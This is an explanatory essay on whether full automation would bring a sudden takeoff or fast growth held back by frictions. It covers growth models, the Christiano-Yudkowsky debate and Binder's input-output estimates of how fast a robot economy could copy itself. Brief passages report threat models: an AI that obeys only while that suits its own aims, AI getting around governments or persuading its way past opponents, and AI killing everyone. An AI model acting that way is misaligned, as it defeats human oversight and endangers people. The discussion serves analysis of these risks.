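# Would AI-driven economic growth be a sudden takeoff or a fast expansion held back by frictions?

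## What the two sides are arguing about

Economists and AI researchers disagree about what would happen to the world economy if machines could do all the work. In the extreme case, AI systems would run the mines, smelters, trucks, factories and power plants. Robots would dig, weld, load and repair, and no step would depend on a human worker. The economy would use part of its output to build more robots, factories and power plants.

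Some people expect AI to cause a hard takeoff, in which ordinary growth gives way to a transformed world within days to months, too quickly for institutions to respond while it happens. Others expect friction-limited growth, which may still be far faster than today's, but delays, scarce inputs, tasks that machines cannot do, weak demand or the law would set its pace.

The missing workers matter because of how machines and people combine today. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a survey of economists' models that they revised in 2025, start from the observation that the two complement each other. A second excavator, say, adds little without a second driver. Factories can turn out more excavators every year while the number of drivers hardly grows, so the drivers end up limiting output. Full automation removes that limit. It means that machines can do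 every task that production needs, physical tasks included, at no more than the cost of human labour. In the simplest model, output (Y) then depends on machines alone:

Y = AK

K is the stock of machines, and A is the number of machines one machine can build in a year. If the owners reinvest a share s of output and machines do not wear out, the stock grows at the rate sA, even without new inventions. If they reinvest everything, the economy grows at the rate A, called its self-reproduction rate or the Von Neumann growth rate.

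### How the argument began

The idea of machines that improve machines is older than these models. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good observed that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that outdid every human at such work "could design even better machines", a passage quoted in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026). Good called the result an intelligence explosion. In a 1993 essay, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge popularised the word "singularity" for such a turning point. *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (Hanson 2001) put the question into an ordinary growth model. While computers cost too much to replace workers, Hanson's economy grows by 4.3% a year. Once they are cheap enough to take over human labour, it grows at a steady 45% a year, doubling every 18 months. In a variant where technology improves with production experience, growth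 can keep accelerating indefinitely. Hanson also cited a projection from past trends that the economy would move to a doubling time of one to two years around 2025, which did not happen.

In late 2008 Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated in a series of blog posts whether AI systems could improve their own capabilities very quickly, or "foom". Hanson argued for gradual change and Yudkowsky for sudden change. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook* collects the posts. Yudkowsky later wrote a technical report, starting from Good's paper, on the growth rates to expect when intelligence is reinvested in making more intelligence. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts how Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, revisited the debate in a 2018 post and defended Hanson's side.

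### Four meanings of "takeoff"

Someone who predicts a fast takeoff may be making a claim about the speed of growth, its shape, its ceiling, or whether people can still steer it. Any one of these claims can be true without the others.

Speed is how much output grows in a year. The most convenient measure is the doubling time, which is about 14 years at 5% annual growth, four years at 19% and one year at 100%. Shape is whether the growth rate stays constant or changes over time. Under exponential growth the rate is constant, so every doubling takes equally long. Under hyperbolic growth the rate rises with output, so each doubling is shorter than the last, and output in the equation reaches infinity at a finite date, which mathematicians call a singularity.

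The ceiling is the level at which growth has to stop, and it may be a long way up. Trammell and Korinek point out that humanity uses energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface. If energy use rose in step with output, output could double about twelve times before energy use reached that rate. That would take about 170 years at 5% growth a year, but only twelve years if output doubled annually, so a very fast-growing economy could reach its physical limits within a single working life.

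People's ability to steer an AI-driven economy depends partly on what kind of AI runs the machines. Instruction-following AI does what its user or owner tells it to do, within the limits they set, and does not pursue aims of its own. An AI that did have its own aims might also obey while that suited them, so good behaviour on an ordinary day doesn't show which kind it is. The equation Y = AK is the same for both kinds because it treats a robot as equipment. An economy run by obedient machines could double every year, and people could lose control of an AI even if the economy was barely growing. Obedience alone also doesn't determine whose instructions count.

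### Equal doublings and shrinking doublings

Suppose that output doubles every year, a rate that some researchers take seriously for a fully automated economy. After ten years it is 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times larger. After eleven it is 2,048 times larger. The numbers become absurd soon enough, but in no year are they infinite. Growth in proportion to output gives this curve:

dY/dt = kY, so Y(t) = Y₀eᵏᵗ

where Y₀ is output at the start, t is time in years, and k is the growth rate (about 0.69 for a yearly doubling).

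Now suppose that the first doubling takes ten years and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The doublings last 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 years and so on, and however many of them one adds up, the total never passes 20 years. Infinitely many doublings fit in before year 20. This happens when growth is proportional to output raised to a power above 1:

dY/dt = kYʳ, with r > 1

If each doubling takes half as long as the one before, then r = 2 and Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − t/20). Growth on this curve starts at 5% a year, which is an ordinary rate.

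| Year | Output if it doubles every year | Output if each doubling takes half as long | Growth rate on the second curve, at that moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 5% a year |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2 | 10% |
| 15 | 32,768 | 4 | 20% |
| 17.5 | about 185,000 | 8 | 40% |
| 19 | 524,288 | 20 | 100% |

The curve with the singularity grows more slowly for almost the whole period and overtakes the yearly doubling only about ten minutes before the end of year 20. We can therefore infer very little about how fast a model's economy grows in the first decade from whether the model contains a singularity, and a forecast can show enormous growth without one.

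No real economy could follow the second curve to its end. The tenth doubling would have to take about a week, the fifteenth about five hours and the twentieth ten minutes. Doubling the world's mines and power plants in a week would mean building as many as already exist within that week. Every economy has some lag between committing resources to new capital and that capital producing anything. Once doublings get as short as that lag, the equation stops describing the economy.

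Ord proves a general version of this for AI that improves AI. Each round of improvement takes some time, which Ord calls the generation time. If the generation time cannot fall below some minimum, only finitely many rounds fit before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, however large, so no singularity can occur. If each round adds a fixed percentage, growth speeds up while the rounds are getting shorter, then settles into a fast exponential, and later flattens as it nears a ceiling. Ord doubts that anyone working on such models expects growth to become infinite. They claim that the rising curve may fit for a while, perhaps across a very large range of capabilities.

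Rising growth rates are also weaker evidence of a singularity than they seem. Ord gives the example of a quantity that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the pattern continued, the quantity would eventually outgrow any exponential but remain finite at every date. Whether growth leads to a singularity depends on how steeply the growth rate climbs as the quantity gets larger, and a few observations of acceleration are not enough to determine that.

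### Christiano's test and Yudkowsky's reply

Christiano proposed a way to tell a slow takeoff from a fast one using world output alone. A takeoff is slow if there is a complete four-year period in which world output doubles before the first one-year period in which it doubles, and similarly an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. This wording comes from AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling*. "Slow" is an odd word for this, since doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, which would be unlike anything the world economy has done. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* objects that Christiano's slow takeoff is a smooth one, which could arrive sooner. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had earlier used "slow" for a takeoff lasting decades or centuries.

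A takeoff can also be slow or fast by this test whether or not it leads to a singularity. On the curve with shrinking doublings, output doubles between year 12 and year 16, and the first one-year doubling begins only in year 18, so the takeoff is slow even though output eventually reaches infinity. An economy that jumped overnight from 5% growth to a steady doubling every year would be a fast takeoff with no singularity.

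Christiano expected the slow version because a cruder form of a technology usually comes before the good one. AI that can raise growth to, say, 50% should arrive years before AI that can double output in a year, since investors would not leave the cruder system unused. A reply posted under *a slow takeoff might still look fast* shows how much this depends on the growth rate of AI output. Suppose AI can fully replace human workers, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and suppose AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling comes when AI goes from matching human output to producing three times as much, which takes the total from 2 to 4. Over the previous four years, AI output had grown from almost nothing to match human output, so the total had already roughly doubled, even without counting any growth in human output. If AI output more than triples each year, the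 four-year doubling may not come first.

Historical evidence slightly favors Christiano's view. In estimates of world output going back to prehistory, the research group AI Impacts found only two apparent cases where output doubled without first having doubled over a period four times as long. One was between 4,000 and 3,000 BC. The other, which is less certain, was between 10,000 and 4,000 BC, around the start of farming. Records from those millennia are thin, but the exceptions fall where one would expect, during a change in how people made their living, and both sides think AI might bring about another such change.

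Yudkowsky rejected the test in a September 2021 online discussion with Christiano, which *MIRI Conversations: Technology Forecasting and Gradualism* introduces. He expected growth to stay near 5% a year until an AI with aims of its own killed everyone within seconds. Christiano had described the opposing view as growth leaping from 3% to 3,000%, which Yudkowsky did not expect. On Yudkowsky's view, there would be no four-year doubling before everyone died, and nobody would be alive to measure a one-year doubling afterwards.

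Much of Yudkowsky's case rests on frictions. He argued that scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, but getting permission to sell it takes years. Rich countries could raise output a great deal by letting people build houses and cross borders, but they choose not to. Smarter AI would face the same rules, so it would add little to GDP until it was smart enough to get around governments. Yudkowsky, who believes in a hard takeoff, thus agrees with sceptics of rapid growth about what holds the economy back. But he draws the opposite conclusion about safety, because he thinks a takeoff could still be coming even if growth is slow.

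The rest of his case concerns the technology. Human brains differ little in design from chimpanzee brains, yet humans can do far more, which suggests to him that a small step in AI design could also bring a very large gain in ability. He compared self-improvement to a nuclear pile, where a tiny increase in the number of neutrons that each reaction sets off can turn a reaction that dies down into one that runs away. Christiano answered that evolution didn't select chimpanzees for their economic usefulness, whereas companies build AI to be useful and will sell each partial success. He added that if some system could run away in a day, an earlier system could probably have done so in a month, and would have got there first.

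Christiano's answer is persuasive for products that companies can sell freely. It is less persuasive where the law keeps a partial success off the market, or where a laboratory has a prototype it has not sold. Christiano and Yudkowsky came close to betting on whether world output would grow by 10% in some year before any catastrophe. Christiano thought this very likely. Yudkowsky said that such a year would look like the start of Christiano's scenario, if AI had clearly caused the growth and it was not a rebound from a pandemic. The bet was impractical because Yudkowsky could collect only after the world had ended.

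### What GDP leaves out

Both men were arguing about gross domestic product (GDP) or its world equivalent, which differs from physical output, the quantity of goods, energy and machines that an economy produces. GDP weights goods by what people pay for them, so when a good becomes plentiful and very cheap, its weight falls.

A hypothetical economy shows how much growth in physical output can differ from measured economic growth. People spend $50 on manufactured goods and $50 on care from other people. Automation then makes a thousand times as many goods at a thousandth of the price, while the amount and price of care stay the same. Physical output of goods has grown a thousandfold, but there are several correct figures for the growth of the whole economy, depending on which prices are used. It has grown about 500-fold at the old prices. At the new prices it has only doubled, from about $50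 to $100, because the original goods would now cost five cents. Statisticians who update the prices year by year would report something in between, roughly 32-fold if spending stayed evenly split throughout.

Care is a weak link in this example, an essential task that improves slowly and so limits total output. Aghion and Jones trace the idea to the economist William Baumol and write that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". A forecast of modest GDP growth can therefore be consistent with a forecast of enormous robot production, and people who cite one against the other may not disagree.

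Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster and the contact author for the AI Impacts study, objects to GDP for a different reason. In his view, the part of a takeoff that matters is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. That could happen years before growth picks up, because winning a political struggle or a war may take less time than building factories and getting products past regulators. A single AI might be enough to win, even if it were still too expensive for ordinary firms to use. Governments might also keep the best systems off the market. As a historical parallel, he points out that European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans by 1700, but growth in world output did not really pick up until about 1850.

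Two of Kokotajlo's scenarios show that Christiano's output test can misclassify takeoffs in both directions. In one, useful AI spreads slowly, everyone has years of warning, and growth then jumps from 3% to 300% without a period at around 30%. The test would label that a fast takeoff. In the other, a government builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 for each hour of its thinking. The AI soon overcomes its opponents by persuasion, but it is too expensive to transform the economy quickly. Output therefore doubles over four years before it doubles in one, and the test labels the takeoff slow. Kokotajlo would rather ask whether small failures give warning before large ones, whether people are paying attention, and how many different developers and systems are involved.

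His argument succeeds against using GDP as a warning sign. It is weaker against using GDP, or physical output, to measure how fast an automated economy would grow, which matters even if control of AI is lost or kept on a different timetable. Another option is to time the technology directly. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* measures takeoff as the time between AI that could do 20% of the cognitive tasks in the world economy and AI that could do all of them, and gives about a 50% chance that this takes under three years. That measure covers only cognitive work, so mines and factories would still have to be built.

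### The starting point in late 2026

AI systems now help make their successors by writing code for new models and running experiments to improve them. Ord reports that the leading companies talk of handing over more and more of this work. METR, a group that measures AI capabilities, rates systems by how long the tasks they can complete would take a skilled person. That length has been growing exponentially or faster, and METR now can't measure beyond its longest tasks, which take 16 hours. All of this work is done on a computer. Trammell and Korinek describe progress in physical work as slower but continuing.

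The growth figures so far look ordinary. US output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, after 2.2% in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). One good quarter means little because growth varies widely from quarter to quarter. The chart accompanying Brown (2026), *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, shows growth of 0.1% in early 2025, 4% one quarter later and 0.2% by the end of that year. World output had grown 3 to 4% a year since 2010, according to the figure Christiano looked up during the 2021 exchange. Even if 4.3% growth lasted, US output would take more than 16 years to double.

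## How fast a fully automated economy could copy itself

In the equation Y = AK, the growth of an automated economy depends on A, the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, has estimated that number from government statistics. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 series of posts, he considers an economy with the factories, materials and production methods of present-day America, but with robots and computers in place of every worker. He estimates that if this economy reinvested everything it made, it would double roughly once a year.

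### What an input-output table records

The statistics come from the input-output tables of the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, which show what every industry buys from every other. The column for aluminium smelting, for instance, lists the electricity, ore and machining that go into a dollar's worth of aluminium. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment that each industry holds. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 Leontief used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points, according to Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, a shorter account for general readers. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost.)

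Two industries are enough to show how a growth rate comes out of such a table. Suppose that an economy makes only steel and machines, with these requirements:

| | For each $100 of steel a year | For each $100 of machines a year |
|---|---|---|
| Steel that goes into the product | $20 | $40 |
| Machines in place | $200 | $100 |
| Machines that wear out each year (10%) | $20 | $10 |

Now suppose the economy makes $50 of steel and $100 of machines a year. The machine makers use $40 of the steel and the steelworks use the other $10. Each industry needs $100 of machines in place, or $200 altogether, and $20 of those wear out every year. Of the $100 of new machines, $20 replace worn-out ones and $80 add to the stock. The stock grows at 80/200, or 0.4 a year, which doubles it in about 21 months.

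No other mix of the two goods can sustain faster growth. With more steel, some would go unused, and with less, the machine makers would run short. An economy that starts with a different mix has to shift towards this one, after which both industries grow at the same rate.

For any number of industries, the same bookkeeping gives

x = Mx + Wx + gCx

where x is the list of outputs, Mx is the materials that production uses up, Wx is the replacement of worn-out capital, and Cx is all the capital in place. The last term, gCx, is then the new capital that lets everything grow at the rate g. Nothing goes to consumers. Only one value of g allows every industry's output to be positive, and that value is the self-reproduction rate. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find it.

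Binder solves the equation for 398 industries. Most equipment in the calculation wears out at 10 to 20% a year and most buildings at 2 to 4%. Private firms also depend on roads, water systems and public power utilities, so Binder adds those to the capital that has to grow, which raises the total from about $27 trillion to about $34 trillion.

### Why labour drops out

A real steelworks also needs workers, which no industry in the table produces. Extra factories would stand idle without more workers, so rich economies consume about four-fifths of what they produce and spend most of the rest replacing what has worn out.

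Robots change this because an industry can make them. Suppose the machine industry in the two-industry economy builds robots, and $10 worth of them can do the work needed for every $100 of output. The economy now needs $215 of machines instead of $200, and growth falls from 0.4 to about 0.37 a year. If the robots cost ten times as much, the economy needs $350 of machines and growth falls to about 0.19. Robot labour, like other equipment, takes up some of the economy's output, but labour no longer limits how large the economy can get.

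Binder prices this equipment as a $30,000 robot body plus a share of a data centre. Humanoid robots now cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, but they contain much the same parts as a car, and Binder expects car-like prices once factories make them in similar numbers. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock and replaces labour costing $30 an hour pays for itself in six weeks. For the computing, Binder uses the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's estimate of how many calculations a second would match a human brain. On that estimate, one server with eight AI chips, costing $425,000 with its share of the building and power supply, could replace more than a hundred office workers.

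The resulting growth rates depend on how many hours a week the equipment runs. They are continuous rates, so 0.69 a year means one doubling a year.

| Use of equipment | If labour cost nothing | With robots and computing | With both at ten times the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| As at present | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| Full capacity within existing shifts | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Round the clock, with normal stops for maintenance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.46 |
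| Every hour of the week, without stops | 1.38 | 1.26 | 0.69 |

At present levels of equipment use, the economy doubles in about 15 months. With equipment running around the clock, it doubles in about ten and a half months. Binder expects a robot economy to operate between the last two rows, because robots could service machines faster than human crews, but equipment would still have to cool down and cutting tools would wear out. These rates assume that machines wear out at the same rate however heavily they are used. If wear rose in proportion to output, the round-the-clock rate would be about 0.025 lower.

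In the table, a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips cuts the growth rate by about two-fifths, which does not support Binder's claim in the shorter article that such a rise "would not impact the growth rate significantly". The economy would still double in about two years. The rise could be more than tenfold, because Carlsmith's plausible range for the brain's computing spans a factor of ten thousand and early AI workers could need more computing than a brain does. Binder accepts that computing costs a thousand times higher could slow growth considerably, but expects them to fall quickly, as the cost of a given level of AI ability has done so far.

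Most of this economy's output would be things that people never buy. Construction would rise from 4.7% of output to 19.5%, and machinery from 1.1% to 17.1%. Robots would be only 1.4% and data centres 0.5%. Moving from today's mix to that one would take several years, perhaps longer if chip factories proved slow to build. The size of the shift is also a reason for some caution about the method. Leontief's steel forecast looked five years ahead in an economy that kept roughly the same mix of industries, whereas this calculation assumes that today's average production methods would still apply when machinery has sixteen times its present share of output.

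Binder repeated the free-labour calculation with coarser data for 18 rich countries and found similar rates, so the result isn't specific to American industry. The exceptions were Ireland and the United Kingdom, where the capital statistics are unreliable. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) also estimated that automated industry using current physical technology could replicate itself about once a year.

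### Ore, oil and electricity

The table doesn't account for copper becoming harder to obtain as more of it is mined. Mining companies dig the best deposits first. The copper content of the ore they mine has fallen from about 2% in 1900 to about 0.5% today, and halving it again would mean processing twice as much rock for each tonne of metal.

Binder tests how much this matters by raising the amount of capital that mining needs and solving the equation again. Starting from 0.79 a year, the effects are:

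| Capital needed per unit of output | Copper, nickel, lead and zinc mining only | Oil and gas extraction only | All mining and extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| 5 times | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| 10 times | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| 20 times | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.17 |

Metals hardly slow growth, because metal mining is such a small part of the economy. Binder estimates that copper mining would need about twice as much capital per tonne if the economy were five times today's size, and a little over three times as much if it were ten times today's size. At some point beyond that, copper could become a real barrier, because in rock with less than about 0.1% copper, the copper atoms are held within the crystals of ordinary minerals, and extracting them may take a hundred to a thousand times as much energy. Manufacturers could switch much of their wiring to aluminium,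 which is bulkier for the same current but lighter and far more plentiful. Iron ore is abundant enough that its cost would barely change.

Oil is a much tighter limit. The world has burned about half of its recoverable oil, leaving about 1,500 billion barrels. Binder estimates that building a second copy of the world's capital stock would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, and that an economy five times today's size would take at least 2,500 billion. At one doubling a year, the oil would run out in the second year. Gas would last somewhat longer and coal much longer, but burning coal on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate.

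An economy that used no fossil fuels would grow more slowly, since solar panels, batteries and reactors require more capital per unit of energy. At the costs the US government's energy laboratory projects for 2030, Binder finds a maximum growth rate of 0.45 a year with solar power and four hours of battery storage, and 0.50 with nuclear power. The doubling time rises from about ten and a half months to between 17 and 18 months. The solar figure is probably too high, because four hours of storage can't power a factory through the night. Binder has since agreed that four hours is not enough and that more batteries could be expensive.

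This affects the headline rate more than Binder's summary suggests. The summary accounts for both poorer ore and the end of fossil fuels by doubling the capital that mining needs, which lowers the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.70. Binder's separate calculations for an electric economy gave 0.45 to 0.50, which seems a better guide to growth after the first one or two doublings. At those rates, the economy would double about every year and a half, still nearly ten times as fast as at 5% growth.

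### What delays do to the growth rate

A factory produces nothing while it is under construction. Take an economy with a stock of capital K that would grow at a rate a if new capital started work immediately, so that dK/dt = aK. If new capital takes T years to enter service, whatever enters service today comes from the output of T years ago, when the stock was smaller:

dK/dt = a·K(t − T)

Trying steady growth at a rate r, so that K grows as exp(r·t), gives

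r·exp(r·t) = a·exp(r·(t − T)), and so r = a·exp(−r·T)

The growth rate r appears on both sides of the equation because a given delay holds back growth more when the economy is growing faster. If a factory takes two years to build and the economy doubles every year, a factory that opens today was started when the economy was a quarter of its current size. One can solve the equation by guessing r, computing the right-hand side and adjusting the guess until the two sides agree.

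| Lag, when a = 0.8 | Growth rate r | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 10 months |
| Six months | 0.59 | 14 months |
| One year | 0.49 | 17 months |
| Two years | 0.38 | 22 months |

A lag slows growth but can't stop it, because the equation gives a positive growth rate for any lag. Delay alone would lengthen the doubling time to five years only if all capital, including equipment, took more than twelve years to start producing anything.

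Long lags also reduce how much other improvements raise growth. If better methods double a from 0.8 to 1.6, the growth rate doubles when there is no lag, but rises only from 0.38 to 0.54 with a two-year lag.

Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. Materials wait an average of about half the construction time before they are used, because the last of them arrive just before the building opens. Binder assumes average lags of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. Buildings and equipment have about equal weight in the fast-growing economy, so the average lag is around 0.3 years. With that lag, the formula lowers the growth rate from 0.70 to 0.59, which matches the figure Binder gets from the full table. The solar economy's rate falls from 0.45 to about 0.40, a doubling time of about 21 months. All these rates assume no consumption,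 which would lower them.

### Redesigning production without new inventions

Firms chose today's production methods when labour was expensive, people had to be on site, and interest rates were low. None of these conditions would hold in an economy of robots that doubles every year. In the third part of the series, Binder asks how fast the economy could grow if firms chose their methods again from existing and past techniques.

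The first change removes whatever industry buys only because it employs people. Offices go, along with payroll departments, staff lunches and the rent on commercial space. Machines that have a driver's cab become 10% cheaper. Binder is most confident about this change, and it raises the growth rate from about 0.68 to 0.88 a year. (The starting point differs slightly from 0.59 because this part uses separate lags for each industry and leaves depletion out.)

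Better management would have a smaller effect. The best tenth of American plants get at least 50% more output from the same inputs than the average plant in their industry. Research attributes about a third of the spread between good and bad plants to management, research, information technology and workers' education. Binder assumes that AI could bring every plant up to standard in these areas. But much of the gain would be savings in labour, which are worth little once labour is cheap.

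Capital could also be flimsier. A machine that lasts 30 years makes sense when interest rates are 5%, but in an economy that doubles every year, output grows a billionfold over those 30 years, and almost all of the machine's service comes when the economy is too large for it to matter. A cheaper machine that wears out sooner is the better investment. There are limits to this, since foundations still have to bear their load and power lines have to carry their current, but it is hard to say where those limits are. Binder took the limits for each kind of capital from estimates by Claude, Anthropic's AI model, with no measurements behind them, so this part of the calculation is weak.

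Industries could also use more labour and less machinery. Binder's robots and computers do a worker's job for about 8% of the present wage, so adding workers would often be cheaper than adding labour-saving equipment. How far an industry would shift towards labour depends on its elasticity of substitution, σ. If labour becomes p times cheaper relative to capital, the industry uses p^σ times as much labour per unit of capital. At σ = 0 the proportions never change. At σ = 0.5, a fall in the wage to 8% of its old level leads to about 3.5 times as much labour per unit of capital. Economists have estimated σ from much smaller wage differences, and Binder warns against taking the result for such a large fall too seriously.

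We can check this last change against history, because American industry used to employ more people and less machinery. Binder computed the self-reproduction rate from input-output tables going back to 1947 and found that it has more than halved since then. Labour-saving investment made workers more productive but increased the capital needed for each unit of output. A 1947 steel mill with fifty workers could therefore suit a robot economy better than a modern one with five workers and far more machinery. For 97 goods similar enough to compare across the decades, Binder had a computer program choose the cheapest method from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 or 2017. Choosing the 1972 method of smelting aluminium also meant using construction and legal services as they were in 1972.

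| Methods of production | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Today's, with the shortest lags Binder thinks feasible | 0.68 | 12 months |
| The same, without what only people need | 0.88 | 9 months |
| With better management, flimsier capital and more labour as well | 1.28 to 1.41 | 6 to 6.5 months |
| Old methods for the most comparable goods, without what only people need | 1.12 | 7 months |
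| Old methods for all 97 goods, with better management and flimsier capital as well | 1.69 to 1.84 | 4.5 to 5 months |

Binder's central estimate is a growth rate between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months. The lower end has much better support, because the rate of 1.12 relies on goods that can be compared by the tonne or kilowatt-hour and on the change Binder trusts most. Higher rates depend on rougher comparisons or guesses about how cheaply a factory could be built.

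These figures also assume optimistically short lags. Binder excludes all the time spent on permits and paperwork and the years that customers now wait for transformers and turbines, and assumes that builders everywhere match the fastest projects on record. Some delays remain because concrete has to harden and computer chips take weeks to make.

Energy is a larger problem. Binder did not redo the depletion estimates for the redesigned economy, but a later part of the series makes a related comparison. Without the capital that serves only people, and before counting any lags, the economy can grow at 1.15 a year on today's energy supply and at 0.48 on solar power with current panels. Most of the gain from redesigning factories disappears if the power stations can't keep up. Doublings of four to eight months therefore need either fossil fuels, which would not last, or solar panels that generate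 the energy used to make them much sooner than today's do. Binder thinks such panels are physically possible, but they would require new engineering.

### The knife-edge objection

None of these economies has a singularity, because the equation gives each a constant growth rate. The redesign in the third part raises that rate only once, and depletion would lower it as the economy grew.

Constant growth of this kind requires a special assumption, as the economist Samuel Hammond explained in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023). In the model Y = AK, doubling capital (K) exactly doubles output (Y). More generally, output could depend on K raised to a power α. If α is slightly below 1, each addition to capital yields less than the one before, and growth eventually fades. If α is slightly above 1, output reaches infinity at a finite date. Growth is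 steady and exponential only when α is exactly 1, which Hammond calls a knife edge. He was writing before Binder's series, about forecasts by Tom Davidson and by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, but Binder's equation relies on the same assumption.

The objection is correct about the very long run, but how much it matters over the next few decades depends on how far α is from 1. If capital grows according to dK/dt = aK^α, its growth rate is aK^(α−1), which changes slowly when α is close to 1. Each economy in the table starts at Binder's growth rate of 0.79 a year, with wear left out for simplicity.

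| α | Growth rate when capital is 1,024 times larger | Years to get there |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 1.12 | 7 |
| 1 | 0.79 | 9 |
| 0.95 | 0.56 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 0.40 | 13 |
| 0.7 | 0.10 | 30 |

With α at 0.9, growth eventually fades, but the economy still grows a thousandfold in 13 years. Growth would be close to ordinary only if α were well below 1.

When machines do all the work, α is likely to be near 1, because a second set of identical mines, factories and robots should produce as much as the first if it has equally good ore and enough energy. Returns diminish today largely because the second factory has no second workforce. In Hammond's example of Qatar, migrants are so plentiful that one more worker adds very little, but they arrive without a matching supply of machines and buildings. In Binder's economy, robots, machines and buildings grow together, but natural resources can't grow with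 them. Binder's mining figures suggest that poorer metal ores lower the growth rate by about 0.02 over the first several doublings, which corresponds to an α of about 0.98 or 0.99. Moving off fossil fuels slows growth far more, but only once.

Hammond also argues that research brings diminishing returns, citing a finding by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that the productivity of American research halves every 13 years. This counts against forecasts in which AI speeds up growth by inventing things, but doesn't affect a calculation that includes no inventions. Trammell and Korinek make a similar distinction in their survey of growth models. They find that machines that can build more machines would dramatically raise the growth rate across a wide range of models, while automated research would speed up the change but might not cause it by itself.

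Hammond and Binder disagree less than they seem to. Hammond accepts that accumulating capital and labour can raise total output, but denies that it raises output per person for long. That is a fair description of economies where every new worker adds to the population, but robots add to output without doing so. Hammond also expects AI to bring a large but temporary rise in growth, and doubts that GDP could grow by 30% a year for long, whereas Binder forecasts physical output without converting it into GDP. Hammond's remaining objection concerns demand. If the owners of capital spent all their income on more capital, Hammond argues, they would end up with something like China's empty cities. An input-output table can't settle whether that would happen, because the decision to reinvest is built into it as an assumption.

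### Possible and likely

In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, a forum post that shares an interview with Binder, Grilo (2026) thinks Binder has shown that an industrial explosion is possible but has said very little about how likely it is. This is an accurate description of the calculation, since every figure in it assumes full automation and the tables don't show when or whether that will happen.

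Economists who predict a few extra percentage points of growth are in effect predicting that machines will not take over all the work, and *The AI Industrial Explosion* allows that they may be right. But Binder argues that this is a prediction about technology, and that economics gives no separate reason to expect slow growth once the machines exist. The requirement that machines do all the work is also less demanding than it sounds, because the growth rate depends mainly on construction, manufacturing, mining and power. It makes little difference whether AI can replace doctors, lawyers or babysitters. A few industrial jobs that still needed people would matter more, because growth would again depend on the size of the workforce.

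Binder argues that automation is likely because machines can already do skilled physical work when someone competent controls them. Operators have handled radioactive material with mechanical arms since the late 1940s, and surgeons have operated through robots. An AI that could do every job a person can do from a computer could take over the controls. This is plausible for work done with hands and tools, but it leaves open when such an AI will arrive. Binder says current systems are not close to this, and reports having tried and failed to automate the job of writing about them.

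Even if full automation is possible, governments might not allow it. Binder replies that a ban in one American state would move the factories to a neighboring state, that a ban across the United States would give China the advantage, and that if both countries agreed to a ban, some third country would allow full automation. Moorhouse (2026), introducing the interview, goes further and says yearly doubling holds "even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation".

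Whether that is true depends on what the regulation does. Rules that only cause delays have a limited effect. Under the lag formula, the economy still doubles in under two years even if the average wait is two years. Rules that cap how much anyone may build could restrict growth more. If a country welcomed robots but refused most applications for new mines, power lines and solar farms, its growth would depend on how many it approved. Competition between countries would put pressure on such limits, but Binder's evidence for how countries would respond is an argument about incentives, which is much weaker than the evidence about steel and machinery.

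## From today's economy to the first doubling

In Binder's calculation, the economy that doubles once a year has a mix of industries unlike any country's. Even if total output stayed the same, the American machinery industry would have to double four times to reach the size that the fastest growth requires, and the basic metals industry would have to double between three and four times. Robots that could do every job would start with plenty of houses, shops and clinics, but too few smelters, machine works and power stations for that growth.

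The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how long it would take to change this. Binder again assumes today's production methods, with machines able to do all the work from the first day.

### A small automated sector

Binder begins with investors who set up a fully automated sector inside an otherwise ordinary economy. Each year the ordinary economy sends it a share f of GDP, and the sector reinvests everything it makes. Its capital K then follows

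dK/dt = gK + fY, so K(t) = (fY/g)·(exp(g·t) − 1)

where g is the self-reproduction rate and Y is the output of the ordinary economy, which stays constant. Total output has doubled when the automated sector also produces Y. If each dollar of yearly output takes c dollars of capital, that happens after

T = (1/g)·ln(1 + gc/f)

Binder gets about five years if f is 13% and about twelve if it is 0.1%. A growth rate of 0.6 a year and three dollars of capital per dollar of output give roughly the same answers:

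| Share of GDP sent to the automated sector | Years until total output doubles |
|---|---|
| 13% | 4.5 |
| 5% | 6.0 |
| 1% | 8.7 |
| 0.1% | 12.5 |

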